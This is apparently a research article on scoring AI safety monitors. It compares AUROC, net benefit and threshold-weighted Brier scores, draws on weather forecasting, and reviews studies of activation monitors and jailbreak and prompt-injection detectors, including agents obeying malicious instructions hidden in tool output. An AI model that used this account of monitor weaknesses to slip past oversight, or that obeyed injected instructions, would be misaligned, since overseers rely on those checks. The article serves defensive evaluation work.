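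They also add a line, taken from cost curves, that shows the net benefit the same model would have with perfect calibration. The faulty version of monitor B flags nothing at a 2% threshold, so its net benefit there is zero, but the added line is at 73.5. A developer who saw this gap would know to recalibrate the monitor instead of replacing it.

### What medical guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. They defend AUROC as a clear measure of ranking, even when the condition is rare, but say that no AUROC value can establish that a model is useful. F1 was the only measure that failed both of their criteria, because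 it can be higher for incorrect probabilities than for correct ones and doesn't properly account for the consequences of errors.

According to Millard and colleagues, decision curves are now the main method for assessing clinical usefulness, and TRIPOD+AI, a set of reporting guidelines for medical prediction models, refers to them. Researchers disagree more about how to handle uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues (2019) argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the higher expected benefit even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They give the example of someone hurrying home who has timed two bus routes, which average 30 and 35 minutes. That person should take the faster route, however uncertain the difference. This is reasonable when both options are equally easy to adopt, but a developer who would have to replace a working monitor has more reason to wait for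 better evidence.

### Applying net benefit to AI monitors

Net benefit can include the cost of running a monitor. Vickers and colleagues (2016) give the example of a prostate model that needs an MRI scan. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one aggressive cancer, even with a perfect test, they should subtract 1/30 from the model's net benefit. For monitors, the calculation can use money directly. On the scale where a review costs 20, B gains 13,500 more than A over 10,000 outputs at the 2% threshold. B is therefore worth choosing only if the extra cost of running it is less than 1.35 per output.

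Unlike AUROC, net benefit depends on the base rate, so a developer can't calculate it directly from a test set with extra dangerous cases. If half the outputs in a test were dangerous, reviewing everything would appear to be the best policy at the 2% threshold, with a net benefit of about 4,900 per 10,000 outputs, compared with 4,490 for monitor B and 3,000 for monitor A. At the real base rate of 1%, reviewing everything is the worst policy. Rousson and Zumbrunn solved the same problem for medical studies in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include. They measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on the test set, then calculate net benefit using a base rate from another source.

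Reviewers' time is harder to fit into the method. Treating one patient doesn't usually prevent another from being treated, although Van Calster and colleagues note that limited resources can affect thresholds in medicine too. In a review queue, each case someone reads takes time away from the others. Monitor B's net benefit of 73.5 at the 2% threshold assumes that staff read all 900 outputs it flags. If they have time for only 500, they catch about 50 dangerous outputs, and the net benefit falls to 40.8. Monitor A needs only 75 reviews to reach 59.7, so it becomes the better choice. Staff would have to read about 730 of B's flagged outputs to match A's net benefit. A developer should therefore calculate net benefit from the cases staff will have time to review, not from all those above the threshold.

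## The case for weighting the thresholds that matter

Net benefit measures a monitor's performance at one decision threshold, and the Brier score averages over all of them. Many developers know roughly when staff will escalate, but not exactly. They can't say whether it will be at 1.5% or 2.5%, but they are sure it won't be at 40%. A threshold-weighted score averages regret over decision thresholds, as the Brier score does, but developers can use what they know to choose how much each threshold counts.

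The main argument for choosing the weights openly is that every score uses some. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy, net benefit, AUROC, the Brier score and log loss are all averages of regret that differ only in which cost ratios they count. A developer who knows roughly where staff will act can choose better weights than any of these measures uses by default.

### Weighting amounts of rain

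The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it originally meant something slightly different. A modern rainfall forecast gives a probability for every amount of rain, and meteorologists usually grade it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the forecast probability that at most z millimetres will fall, and y is the amount that fell, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

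where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the rain came to z or less and 0 if it came to more. For any single amount z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "will more than z fall?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all possible amounts.

The threshold-weighted CRPS gives some amounts more weight than others:

twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz.

Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, credits this weighted score to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and to Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011. If the weight w(z) is 1 above 50 mm and 0 below, the score depends only on how well the forecast handled amounts above 50 mm. The UK Met Office has used the method to report how well it forecasts extreme temperatures.

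This score weights outcome thresholds, such as 50 mm of rain, but a team setting an escalation threshold needs a score that weights decision thresholds, such as a 2% chance. When the outcome can only be safe (0) or dangerous (1), F(z) is the same for every z between 0 and 1. The integral is then the ordinary Brier score multiplied by a constant, so no choice of w can change which monitor scores better.

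Similarly, a weather bureau could score its rain forecasts with all the weight on amounts above 100 mm, and the score would still give equal weight to people who act on an 80% chance and people who act on a 2% chance. Weighting outcomes makes sense for a monitor when harm varies in severity and the developer cares most about the worst harms, but the decision thresholds need their own weights.

### The forecaster's dilemma

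*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the problem with simply giving extra weight to the dangerous cases, which are the ones people worry about. If people judge forecasters only on the catastrophes that happened, a forecaster's best strategy is to predict catastrophe every time. People often do judge forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had struck without a public warning and killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

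Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When they graded only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with the first forecaster's 2.12.

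Milder weighting distorts reports too. Suppose a developer multiplies the squared error on dangerous cases by ten, and a case has a true 2% chance of being dangerous. A monitor that reports q has an expected penalty of

10 × 0.02 × (1 − q)² + 0.98 × q²,

which is lowest when q = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.98), or 17%. The supplier of the monitor would therefore do best to report 17% for a 2% risk, and a customer who suspends accounts above 10% would suspend this one. Zhu and colleagues criticise an earlier weighted Brier score for assigning weights in this way, separately to patients with and without the disease. They consider such weights hard to interpret, because they don't correspond to the costs of any decision.

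A test set with extra dangerous cases has the same effect, even if nobody intended the weighting. If half of the test cases are dangerous but only 1 in 100 deployment cases is, a monitor scores best on the test by reporting 67% for a case whose true risk in deployment is 2%.

Choosing the test cases by their forecasts instead of their outcomes doesn't help much. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency comparing an automated system with a team who can see the automated forecast before issuing their own. The agency cares about hours with at least 20 mm of rain.

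- If it grades only the hours when 20 mm fell, the team should forecast as though heavy rain were certain.
- If it grades the hours for which either forecast reached 20 mm, the team can bring an hour into the test by forecasting exactly 20 whenever they expect that to beat the automated figure.
- If it also includes every hour when 20 mm fell, the team has a reason to forecast 19.9 in many of the remaining hours.
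- If it grades only the hours for which the automated forecast reached 20 mm, the developers of the automated system can cap its forecasts at 19.9, and no comparison takes place.

AI companies that label only the cases their monitor flagged have a similar problem, since the monitor's own scores determine which cases anyone grades.

The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the dilemma because its weights depend on the threshold, not on the outcome (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022, *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*). Every case stays in the test with the same weights, however it turns out. Weights on decision thresholds keep a score proper for the same reason.

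### The bounded Brier score

The simplest threshold-weighted score for a monitor spreads its weight evenly between two decision thresholds, a and b, and gives none to the rest. Flores and colleagues show how to calculate it without working out the regret at each threshold. Raise any score below a to a, lower any score above b to b, and leave the others alone. Call the result clip(s). Clipping the outcome y in the same way turns a safe case into a and a dangerous one into b. Then

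bounded Brier score = mean of [(y − clip(s))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a)).

The second square removes the penalty that even a perfect monitor would get after clipping. The result is the average regret over cost ratios from a to b. (Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 here as well.)

With thresholds from 1% to 3%, monitor A's score of 0.80 becomes 0.03 and its score of 0.004 becomes 0.01. The 60 dangerous outputs with high scores add nothing. Each of the 15 false alarms adds 0.03² − 0.01² = 0.0008, and each of the 40 misses adds 0.99² − 0.97² = 0.0392. The sum is 1.58, and dividing it by 2 × 0.02 gives 39.5 per 10,000 outputs. The same steps for monitor B, with 810 false alarms and 10 misses, give 26.0.

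| Average regret per 10,000 outputs | Thresholds 1–3% | Thresholds 5–9% | All thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 39.5 | 38.3 | 25.9 |
| Monitor B | 26.0 | 66.0 | 45.5 |
| Review nothing | 98.0 | 93.0 | 50.0 |

Teams that escalate at around 2% should use B, and teams that escalate at around 7% should use A. AUROC ranks B higher for both groups and the Brier score ranks A higher for both, so relying on either measure would lead one group to choose the wrong monitor.

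The score can also be expressed as losses. If escalating a dangerous output prevents a loss of 1,000, losses from errors total 26,000 per 10,000 outputs with B and 39,500 with A. Flores and colleagues also suggest rescaling the score so that a perfect monitor gets 100% and a naive policy gets 0%. This gives the bounded score a meaningful zero point, which is what makes net benefit easy to interpret. When the naive policy is to review nothing, B scores 73% and A scores 60% over thresholds from 1% to 3%.

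None of A's or B's scores lie between 1% and 3%, so in this example the bounded score equals the regret at 2%. The two differ when scores fall inside that interval. If a dangerous case's score drops from 2.01% to 1.99%, its regret at the 2% threshold rises from 0 to 0.98. The bounded score changes only slightly, because the drop affects only the thresholds between 1.99% and 2.01%. This makes the bounded score steadier when most of the relevant scores are close to the threshold.

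Taggart had already published a more general version in 2021. He splits the squared error into a sum of parts, one for each interval of decision thresholds, and shows that each part is a proper score. For yes-or-no outcomes, his formula for all thresholds above a is the same as the bounded Brier score from a to 1, apart from scaling. Flores and colleagues add the clipping formula, which needs only two ordinary Brier score calculations.

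### The link to net benefit, and a reply to Assel

Averaging net benefit across thresholds can rank monitors differently from averaging regret, because net benefit gives more weight to high thresholds. If the thresholds run from 1% to 3%, the highest gets only about 2% more weight than the lowest, which is too little to matter. But if they run from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians gave for ovarian surgery, the highest gets nearly 60% more.

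Flores and colleagues replied to Assel by proposing to average over fewer thresholds. They tested this by simulating Assel's examples with a million patients and calculating the bounded score for thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test had a far worse ordinary Brier score than the specific one (0.41 against 0.14) but a better bounded score (0.12 against 0.18, without the division by 2). It also had the higher net benefit at 5% and 10%. Of the eight tests and models they compared, only the policy of treating everyone ranked clearly differently on the bounded score than on net benefit at 5%. It did worse on the bounded score because it has no net benefit at 20%.

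Part of that simulation looks wrong. The model that Flores and colleagues label "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk, although both have the same AUROC. If the models differ only in calibration, the well-calibrated one should not do worse on any proper score in a sample so large. But the figures for the two yes-or-no tests, which are easy to check by hand, are correct, and they are enough to answer Assel's main example.

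### An interval or a curve

Weights that stop dead at 1% and 3% are a little artificial. Zhu and colleagues use a smooth curve instead, from the family of beta distributions, in which the weight on cost ratio c is proportional to

c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β to 1 gives the even weights of the Brier score. Setting them to 2 and 8, or to 3 and 15, gives a curve that peaks at a threshold of one eighth, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. The second curve is narrower, so it suits a group of patients with similar priorities. Both curves give every threshold some weight, so the resulting scores are strictly proper. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, Hand's H measure is a rescaled version of their score with the same weights. Miscalibration worsens their score but not the H measure.

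Flores and colleagues prefer an interval because experts can usually name the lowest and highest thresholds they would consider, but few can say how spread out a beta curve should be. Zhu and colleagues think a roughly suitable curve is enough, and their two curves ranked the models in a prostate-cancer study in the same order.

Weighting thresholds with a beta curve is less safe when danger is rare. Suppose a developer expects thresholds of around 2% and picks a curve that peaks there, with α = 2 and β = 50. More than half of the curve's weight lies above 3%, and its average cost ratio is 3.8%. Monitor A then scores 38.8 per 10,000 outputs and monitor B scores 40.2. Lower is better, so the developer would choose A. With β = 98, the average cost ratio is 2%, and the developer would choose B, which scores 26.0 to A's 38.6. Few developers would know which of these curves matched their beliefs,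 but a range such as "between 1% and 3%" is easy to understand.

Within a narrow interval, the shape of the weights hardly matters. The bounded log loss that Flores and colleagues also offer gives more weight to lower thresholds, but over the interval from 1% to 3% it lowers the average cost ratio only from 2.0% to 1.8%. The choice of endpoints matters much more. With the lower end at 1%, B scores better if the upper end is below about 6.3%, and A scores better if it is somewhat above that.

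### Several tiers of escalation

Many monitors trigger more than one response. Suppose staff review an output when its probability of danger is above 2%, and the system blocks it above 30%. The developer can put all the weight on those two thresholds and add up the regret. With equal weights, each output costs:

| Response | Output is safe | Output is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.68 |
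| Review | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Block | 0.32 | 0 |

A dangerous output that gets no response is a miss at both thresholds, so its penalty is 0.98 + 0.70. A safe output that the system blocks is a false alarm at both, so its penalty is 0.02 + 0.30.

Monitor A's total is 72 per 10,000 outputs and monitor B's is 96. B is better for reviews, but it never gives a score above 10%, so it never blocks anything. Equal weights imply that blocking prevents as much additional loss as reviewing does. B would be the better choice only if the losses at stake in the review decision were at least 2.8 times those in the blocking decision. A developer who finds that plausible could use B for reviews and A for blocking, if running both is affordable.

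Taggart and colleagues describe this type of score for forecasts of a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning. The score is a special case of FIRM ("fixed risk multicategorical"), a framework they developed at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology.

### The Bureau's score for tiered warnings

FIRM's main use is for warnings whose tiers depend on how severe the weather will be. The designers of a warning service choose the outcome thresholds, a weight for each one, and a single decision threshold that applies to them all. In the Bureau's rainfall example, the outcome thresholds are 50 mm and 100 mm, their weights are 1 and 4, and the decision threshold is 25%. A false alarm costs 0.25 times the weight and a miss costs 0.75 times the weight. Adding up the errors at both outcome thresholds gives the scoring matrix:

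| Forecast | Up to 50 mm fell | 50–100 mm fell | Over 100 mm fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Very heavy rain | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

A forecaster minimises the expected penalty by issuing the highest warning whose outcome threshold has more than a 25% chance of being passed. The weights affect only how much each mistake counts when the Bureau compares forecasters, not this rule.

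The automated system's average penalty on the Bureau's 78,713 forecasts was 7.05 per thousand, and the official forecast's was 7.21, calculated from the counts of each error. Taggart and colleagues report slightly higher averages of 7.2 and 7.4. The difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance, because their average penalties differed on only 32 of the 731 days. Misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty but only 49% of the official forecast's. The score is a simple sum, so the Bureau can see this breakdown without a separate analysis.

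When costs are hard to estimate, Taggart and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that makes each weight inversely proportional to how often the weather passes that outcome threshold. Rain passed 50 mm about 4.6 times as often as it passed 100 mm, which is roughly why the weights are 1 and 4. Equal weights would let a system that is bad at forecasting extreme rain get a good score, because extreme rain is so rare. The rule is of little use at the top of the scale for AI monitors, because a grade of harm that has never occurred has an observed frequency of zero, which gives no usable weight.

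The Bureau has also used FIRM on a live service. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) reports that the Bureau's heatwave forecasts predicted too much heat several days ahead, which significantly worsened their scores. It also found that warnings for a whole district can be biased even if the forecast for every point on the map is perfectly calibrated, especially when the warning rule uses a probability far from 50%. Developers who combine calibrated scores for single actions into an alert about a whole trajectory should check for the same bias.

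### Different decision thresholds for different harms

Using a single decision threshold for all severities is restrictive. A minor policy breach may be worth a reviewer's time only if it is probable, while a 1% chance of a catastrophe may justify waking people up. Taggart and colleagues nevertheless advised against varying the threshold in public warnings, because it can produce strange advice. Suppose the lower warning requires a 90% chance of passing its outcome threshold and the higher warning requires 10%, and the actual chances are 84% and 16%. The forecaster then has reason to issue the higher warning but not the lower one. Under FIRM's penalties, issuing no warning and issuing the higher warning would be equally good choices, and issuing the lower warning would be worse than both.

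Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, solve this by asking forecasters for a separate probability range at each level of severity. The service then issues the highest warning that any of these ranges calls for. They illustrate it with an imaginary town on a river:

| River height | Consequence | Miss compared with false alarm | Decision threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
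| Over 3 m | A low causeway floods | Equally bad | 50% | 1 |
| Over 4 m | The primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | 3 |
| Over 6 m | A third of the town is cut off | 4 times as bad | 20% | 10 |

The score is the weighted sum of the regret in the three rows. The decision threshold reflects how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, while the weight reflects how much is at stake in the decision. An unnecessary evacuation and a stranded neighbourhood are both much worse than a misplaced detour sign, so the evacuation decision gets more weight.

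Taggart and Wilke insist that each level should mean "at least this severe". Suppose the lowest warning requires a 10% chance. If the levels were separate categories, a forecast of an 11% chance of moderate flooding and no chance of anything worse would trigger a warning, but a forecast that gives moderate, severe and extreme flooding a 9% chance each would not, although the chance of some flooding is 27%. A monitor that gives separate probabilities to several grades of harm could fail in the same way.

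This is the closest match in weather forecasting to OpenAI's rule of paging its teams about a "likely violation of a critical security boundary". That rule also combines an outcome threshold with a decision threshold. To grade a monitor on it, OpenAI would have to say what probability counts as likely and how much the decision to page matters compared with decisions about lesser violations.

### Scores outside the interval

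The bounded score gives no weight to thresholds outside its interval, so it is proper but not strictly proper. If the interval is 1% to 3%, a report of 10% gets the same score as a report of 90%.

This matters when reviewers are short of time. An improved version of monitor B could split the 900 high-scoring outputs into 150 with a 40% chance of being dangerous and 750 with a 4% chance. Its bounded score would still be 26.0, but a team with time for 150 reviews would find 60 dangerous outputs with the new version and about 15 with the old one.

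Giving every threshold a little weight fixes this. If 90% of the weight goes on thresholds from 1% to 3%, and the other 10% is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the original B scores 28.0 and the improved version 27.1. The score is now strictly proper, and the improved version's better ordering lowers its score. Monitor A scores 38.1, so the choice between A and B stays the same. A would overtake B only if the evenly spread part had more than about 41% of the weight. Allen lists smooth weight functions that serve the same purpose in weather forecasting.

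Ten percent is an arbitrary figure, and for a team that works through a queue, counting the dangerous cases in the top K is more direct. The small extra weight is better as a safeguard in case the score later triggers some other response.

Allen also warns that weighted scores may be less able to detect that one forecaster is better than another overall, although a difference they do detect is easier to interpret. A developer with few dangerous test cases may therefore be unable to tell from the bounded score which of two monitors is better.

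### Weights that flatter a monitor

Whoever chooses the weights can decide which monitor scores better. The supplier of monitor A could report results for thresholds from 5% to 9%, where A's regret is little more than half of B's. The supplier of B could report results for 1% to 3%, where B does better. Both reports would be correct, and both ranges would sound reasonable. AUROC has many faults, but a supplier can't adjust it this way.

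The customer, or whoever runs the benchmark, can prevent a supplier from choosing favourable weights afterwards by fixing them before anyone sees the results. Taggart and Wilke recommend telling forecasters the weights in advance for a different reason, so that they know where to concentrate their effort. Fixing the weights works less well for a published benchmark, because no single set suits readers with different thresholds.

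For those readers, a Murphy diagram, with its plot of regret against the threshold, is better than any single score, because nobody has to choose weights in order to publish it. These are some of the points on the diagram for monitors A and B, again per 10,000 outputs:

| Decision threshold | Monitor A | Monitor B | Better of reviewing all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39.9 | 14.0 | 49.5 |
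| 1% | 39.8 | 18.0 | 99.0 |
| 2% | 39.5 | 26.0 | 98.0 |
| 5% | 38.8 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| 10% | 37.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 30% | 32.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The curve shows that B is better at low thresholds, becomes worse somewhere between 2% and 5%, and is useless from 10% upwards. The bounded Brier score for any interval is the average height of the curve over that interval, so readers can work out the score for their own range. A supplier who published the whole curve could not hide poor results by choosing a favourable interval.

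When the curves on a diagram cross inside the range that matters to a team, the team still has to decide which thresholds count most before it can choose a monitor. The diagram also doesn't account for how much is at stake at each threshold.

### Use on AI monitors

No published evaluation of an AI monitor appears to use a threshold-weighted score, although software for calculating such scores exists. Flores and colleagues provide a Python package, briertools, that calculates the bounded scores and draws the regret curves. Another Python package, scores, implements Taggart and Wilke's method, and an R package implements Allen's weighted scores.

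The more serious obstacle is that the method requires probabilities, so a developer would first have to calibrate a suspicion rating from 1 to 10. If the benchmark has a higher share of dangerous cases than deployment does, the developer must also convert the scores to deployment odds before clipping them. The developer then averages the penalties separately for safe and dangerous cases and combines the two averages in their deployment proportions. Without the conversion, the score would measure the monitor's performance on decisions that nobody makes in deployment.

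## Do the measures pick different monitors?

The example of monitors A and B was built to make the measures disagree. Real monitors may be more alike than A and B. If the monitor with the best AUROC usually also had the best detection rate and the lowest regret, developers could use whichever measure was easiest to calculate.

Some of the evidence people cite doesn't show whether the measures would lead to different choices of monitor. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss a third of dangerous cases at an acceptable false-alarm rate. That is a good reason not to deploy it based on its AUROC, but it doesn't mean that choosing by AUROC led to the wrong monitor, because the alternatives may be even worse.

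### Activation monitors

In October 2026, Gao compared a monitor that reads text, one that reads a model's activations, and one that combines the two on each of several tasks. The tasks included recognising high-stakes prompts, predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, and predicting whether an agent in AgentDojo would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Gao set the thresholds before the test, using separate safe cases, to keep the false-alarm rate within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence.

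| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes prompts | Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| High-stakes prompts | Combined | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 72% | 78% |
| Refusals | Combined | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5% | 58% |
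| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 5% | 53% |
| AgentDojo | Combined | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |

A developer who chose a monitor by AUROC would have chosen well on high-stakes prompts and refusals, because the combined monitor had the highest AUROC on both tasks and also had or tied for the highest detection rate at both budgets. The same held for refusals when Gao counted only the 762 requests that were not in the training data.

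AUROC barely reflected how much the choice of monitor mattered, though. On high-stakes prompts, the combined monitor led the text monitor by less than 0.02 in AUROC but by 26 percentage points in detection at the 5% budget. A high AUROC also didn't guarantee good detection. Gao had set a minimum of 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. Cautious thresholds explain part of the shortfall, since the combined monitors' actual false-alarm rates at the 5% budget were only 0.7% and 2.4%.

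On AgentDojo, the activation monitor had the highest AUROC of the three but caught 20 of 38 dangerous cases at the 10% budget, while the other two each caught 22. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

Gao also tested a version of the activation monitor that averaged activations over the whole request instead of reading them at its last word fragment. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget and only four at the 10% budget. The AUROC and the detection rates are not directly comparable, because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts by the agent and the detection rates on cases of up to ten attempts each. The monitor also raised no false alarms at either budget, so its thresholds were much stricter than intended, and lower ones might have caught more cases. Still, a developer who picked this version for its AUROC and used the planned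 thresholds would have had almost no protection.

Gao also produced a reversal on purpose, by retraining the activation monitor for refusals to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This experiment was exploratory, because Gao had already seen the test results. Training a monitor for a particular budget also doesn't reliably improve detection at that budget. When Gao trained a version for the 5% budget, detection there fell from 72% to 57%.

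### Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors

Reversals can be more common at stricter budgets. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. The tests used twelve attack families on four models, with thresholds set using prompts from real users. The table shows which detector came first on each measure, averaged over the families.

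| Model under attack | Highest AUROC | Most detected, 5% budget | Most detected, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Linear probe | Linear probe | Linear probe |
| Llama-3 | MTK | MTK | Linear probe |
| Mistral | MTK | MTK | Linear probe |
| Vicuna | HiddenDetect | MTK | MTK |

All three of these detectors use activations. The linear probe is a simple classifier, and MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of known safe and malicious prompts. The detector with the highest AUROC also detected the most attacks on three of the four models at the 5% budget, but on only one at the 1% budget. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.962 versus 0.938) but detected far fewer attacks at the 1% budget (17% versus 42%).

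A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, had an AUROC of 0.57 on Llama-2, not much better than guessing, while MTK had an AUROC of 0.935. But at the 1% budget, the filter detected 17% of attacks and MTK detected 12.5%. The filter is good at catching attacks that contain strange strings of characters but poor at catching fluent ones. Like monitor A, it catches some attacks with very few false alarms, but few more as the threshold drops.

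Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt two of the detectors. The adaptations matter less for comparing the measures, since every measure was computed from the same scores.

Versions of one detector can also score similarly on one measure and very differently on another. MTK selects its reference prompts at random, and Tehabsim and colleagues ran it with 50 random seeds. Average AUROC changed relatively little, but on Mistral the detection rate for one family of attacks ranged from 0 to 100%. The seeds in MTK's released configuration ranked first or second by average AUROC on all four models. A developer who chose a seed by average AUROC would learn little about which attacks the detector would miss.

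Some apparent reversals may be due to chance. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained each detector on three random splits of the data. One of their tests included harmless prompts that resemble attacks. On that test, a simple model based on word frequencies had a higher AUROC than DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
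|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.92 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.88 | 35% | 60% | 64% |

DeBERTa had a higher detection rate at the two lower false-alarm rates. But at the 5% false-alarm rate, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three splits, so its six-point lead there is weak evidence that it is the better monitor.

On a broader test, the measures mostly agreed. RoBERTa, another fine-tuned language model, had a higher AUROC than DeBERTa and a higher detection rate at all three false-alarm rates. DeBERTa was slightly ahead on accuracy and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the safe and dangerous classes), both of which use a single threshold.

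### Breast-cancer models

Flores and colleagues calculated a threshold-weighted score for models that predict breast cancer, using the range of 1.66% to 3% in which guidelines disagree about tamoxifen. They compared two logistic regressions, which are simple statistical models, with two versions of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained one XGBoost version with an internal threshold of 2%.

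| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss | Bounded Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, trained at 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The logistic model with breast density has the best AUROC, the standard XGBoost has the best log loss by a very small margin, and the XGBoost trained at 2% has the best bounded score. The 2% model has by far the worst Brier score over all thresholds, but its bounded score is 18% lower than the others', and lower is better. Flores and colleagues found that it still had the best bounded score when they changed the range moderately. They give no confidence intervals for the scores.

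Miscalibration probably explains much of the reversal. The other three models have identical bounded scores despite their different AUROCs, which is what would happen if they gave hardly any patient a risk above 1.66%. Using any of them would then be much like prescribing the drug to nobody. On the same scale, prescribing it to everybody would score about 0.00061, which is better than all three. (The scores in the table appear not to have been divided by the width of the range, which doesn't affect the order.)

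If this explanation is right, recalibrating one of the three might have achieved much of the improvement that retraining did. The example still counts against the usual measures, because a doctor choosing by either AUROC or the full Brier score would have passed over the only model that did better than treating everyone.

### Extreme heat and heavy rain

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology used a weighted score to find out whether its meteorologists should keep editing automated temperature forecasts. Earlier checks had shown that the edits could make the forecasts worse, as in the Northern Territory's 2016 dry season. Forecasters came to rely mainly on the automated figures but still adjusted them in extreme heat, believing that this helped.

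In *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) tested that belief on maximum temperatures in the summer of 2019–20, when Australia had catastrophic bushfires. Ordinary mean squared error showed no significant difference between automated forecasts and those edited by meteorologists. A version that counted only temperatures above each station's 97th percentile favoured the edited forecasts, and the difference was significant for forecasts one to three days ahead. At the shorter of these ranges, editing gave about one extra day of warning at the same accuracy, an improvement that has historically taken physical weather models about a decade.

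The weighted score broke a tie here but did not reverse a ranking. It weighted outcome thresholds (how hot the day would be), not decision thresholds. The result shows that an average can hide a useful difference in the cases people care about most, but it is only indirect evidence for weighting probabilities around 2%.

In a comparison of rainfall forecasts, the winner did depend on the measure. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared GraphCast, an AI weather model, with HRRR, a physical model that covers the United States at 3 km resolution. The study checked six-hour rainfall totals from 973 daily runs, from January 2022 to August 2024, against weather station readings. It turned each forecast into probabilities by treating the values at all the grid points around a station as equally likely.

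When the two models used areas of similar size, HRRR had the better CRPS at every lead time up to 48 hours. CRPS covers all amounts of rain. When it was weighted to count only amounts above the local 99th percentile, HRRR was better at short lead times but not at longer ones. An organisation that cared mainly about extreme rain two days ahead would therefore have no reason to prefer HRRR.

The way Loveday and Hertneky matched forecasts to stations also affected the results. When they used only a single grid point from each model, HRRR had the better CRPS for the first 24 hours, but GraphCast did better on extreme rain at every lead time. A detailed model that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized for both a false alarm and a miss, while a smoother forecast that leaves the storm out is penalized only for the miss. An AI monitor that flags the step after a dangerous action would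 also be penalized twice if a developer graded it action by action, but not if the developer graded whole trajectories.

### When to expect a reversal

A monitor whose ROC curve is above another's at every false-alarm rate has a higher AUROC and detects more under any budget. It also has lower regret at every cost ratio if staff use the best threshold for each monitor. Measures based on ranking can disagree only when the curves cross.

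The part of the ROC curve below a 1% false-alarm rate can add at most 0.01 to AUROC, so most of MTK's 0.024 lead over the linear probe on Llama-3 must have come from higher false-alarm rates. That lead gives little reason to expect MTK to detect more than the probe at a 1% false-alarm rate.

AUROC is a better guide when the monitors' scores have similar distributions. If a monitor's scores for safe and dangerous cases follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines its whole ROC curve, so the curves of two such monitors never cross. For example, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean a detection rate of about 73% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%.

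Real scores can be far from this pattern. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of attacks against Llama-2, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that it detected only 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the attacks scored just below the stricter threshold, so a small change in the threshold greatly changed the detection rate. Crossings are also likely when two monitors catch different kinds of danger, as MTK and the perplexity filter do.

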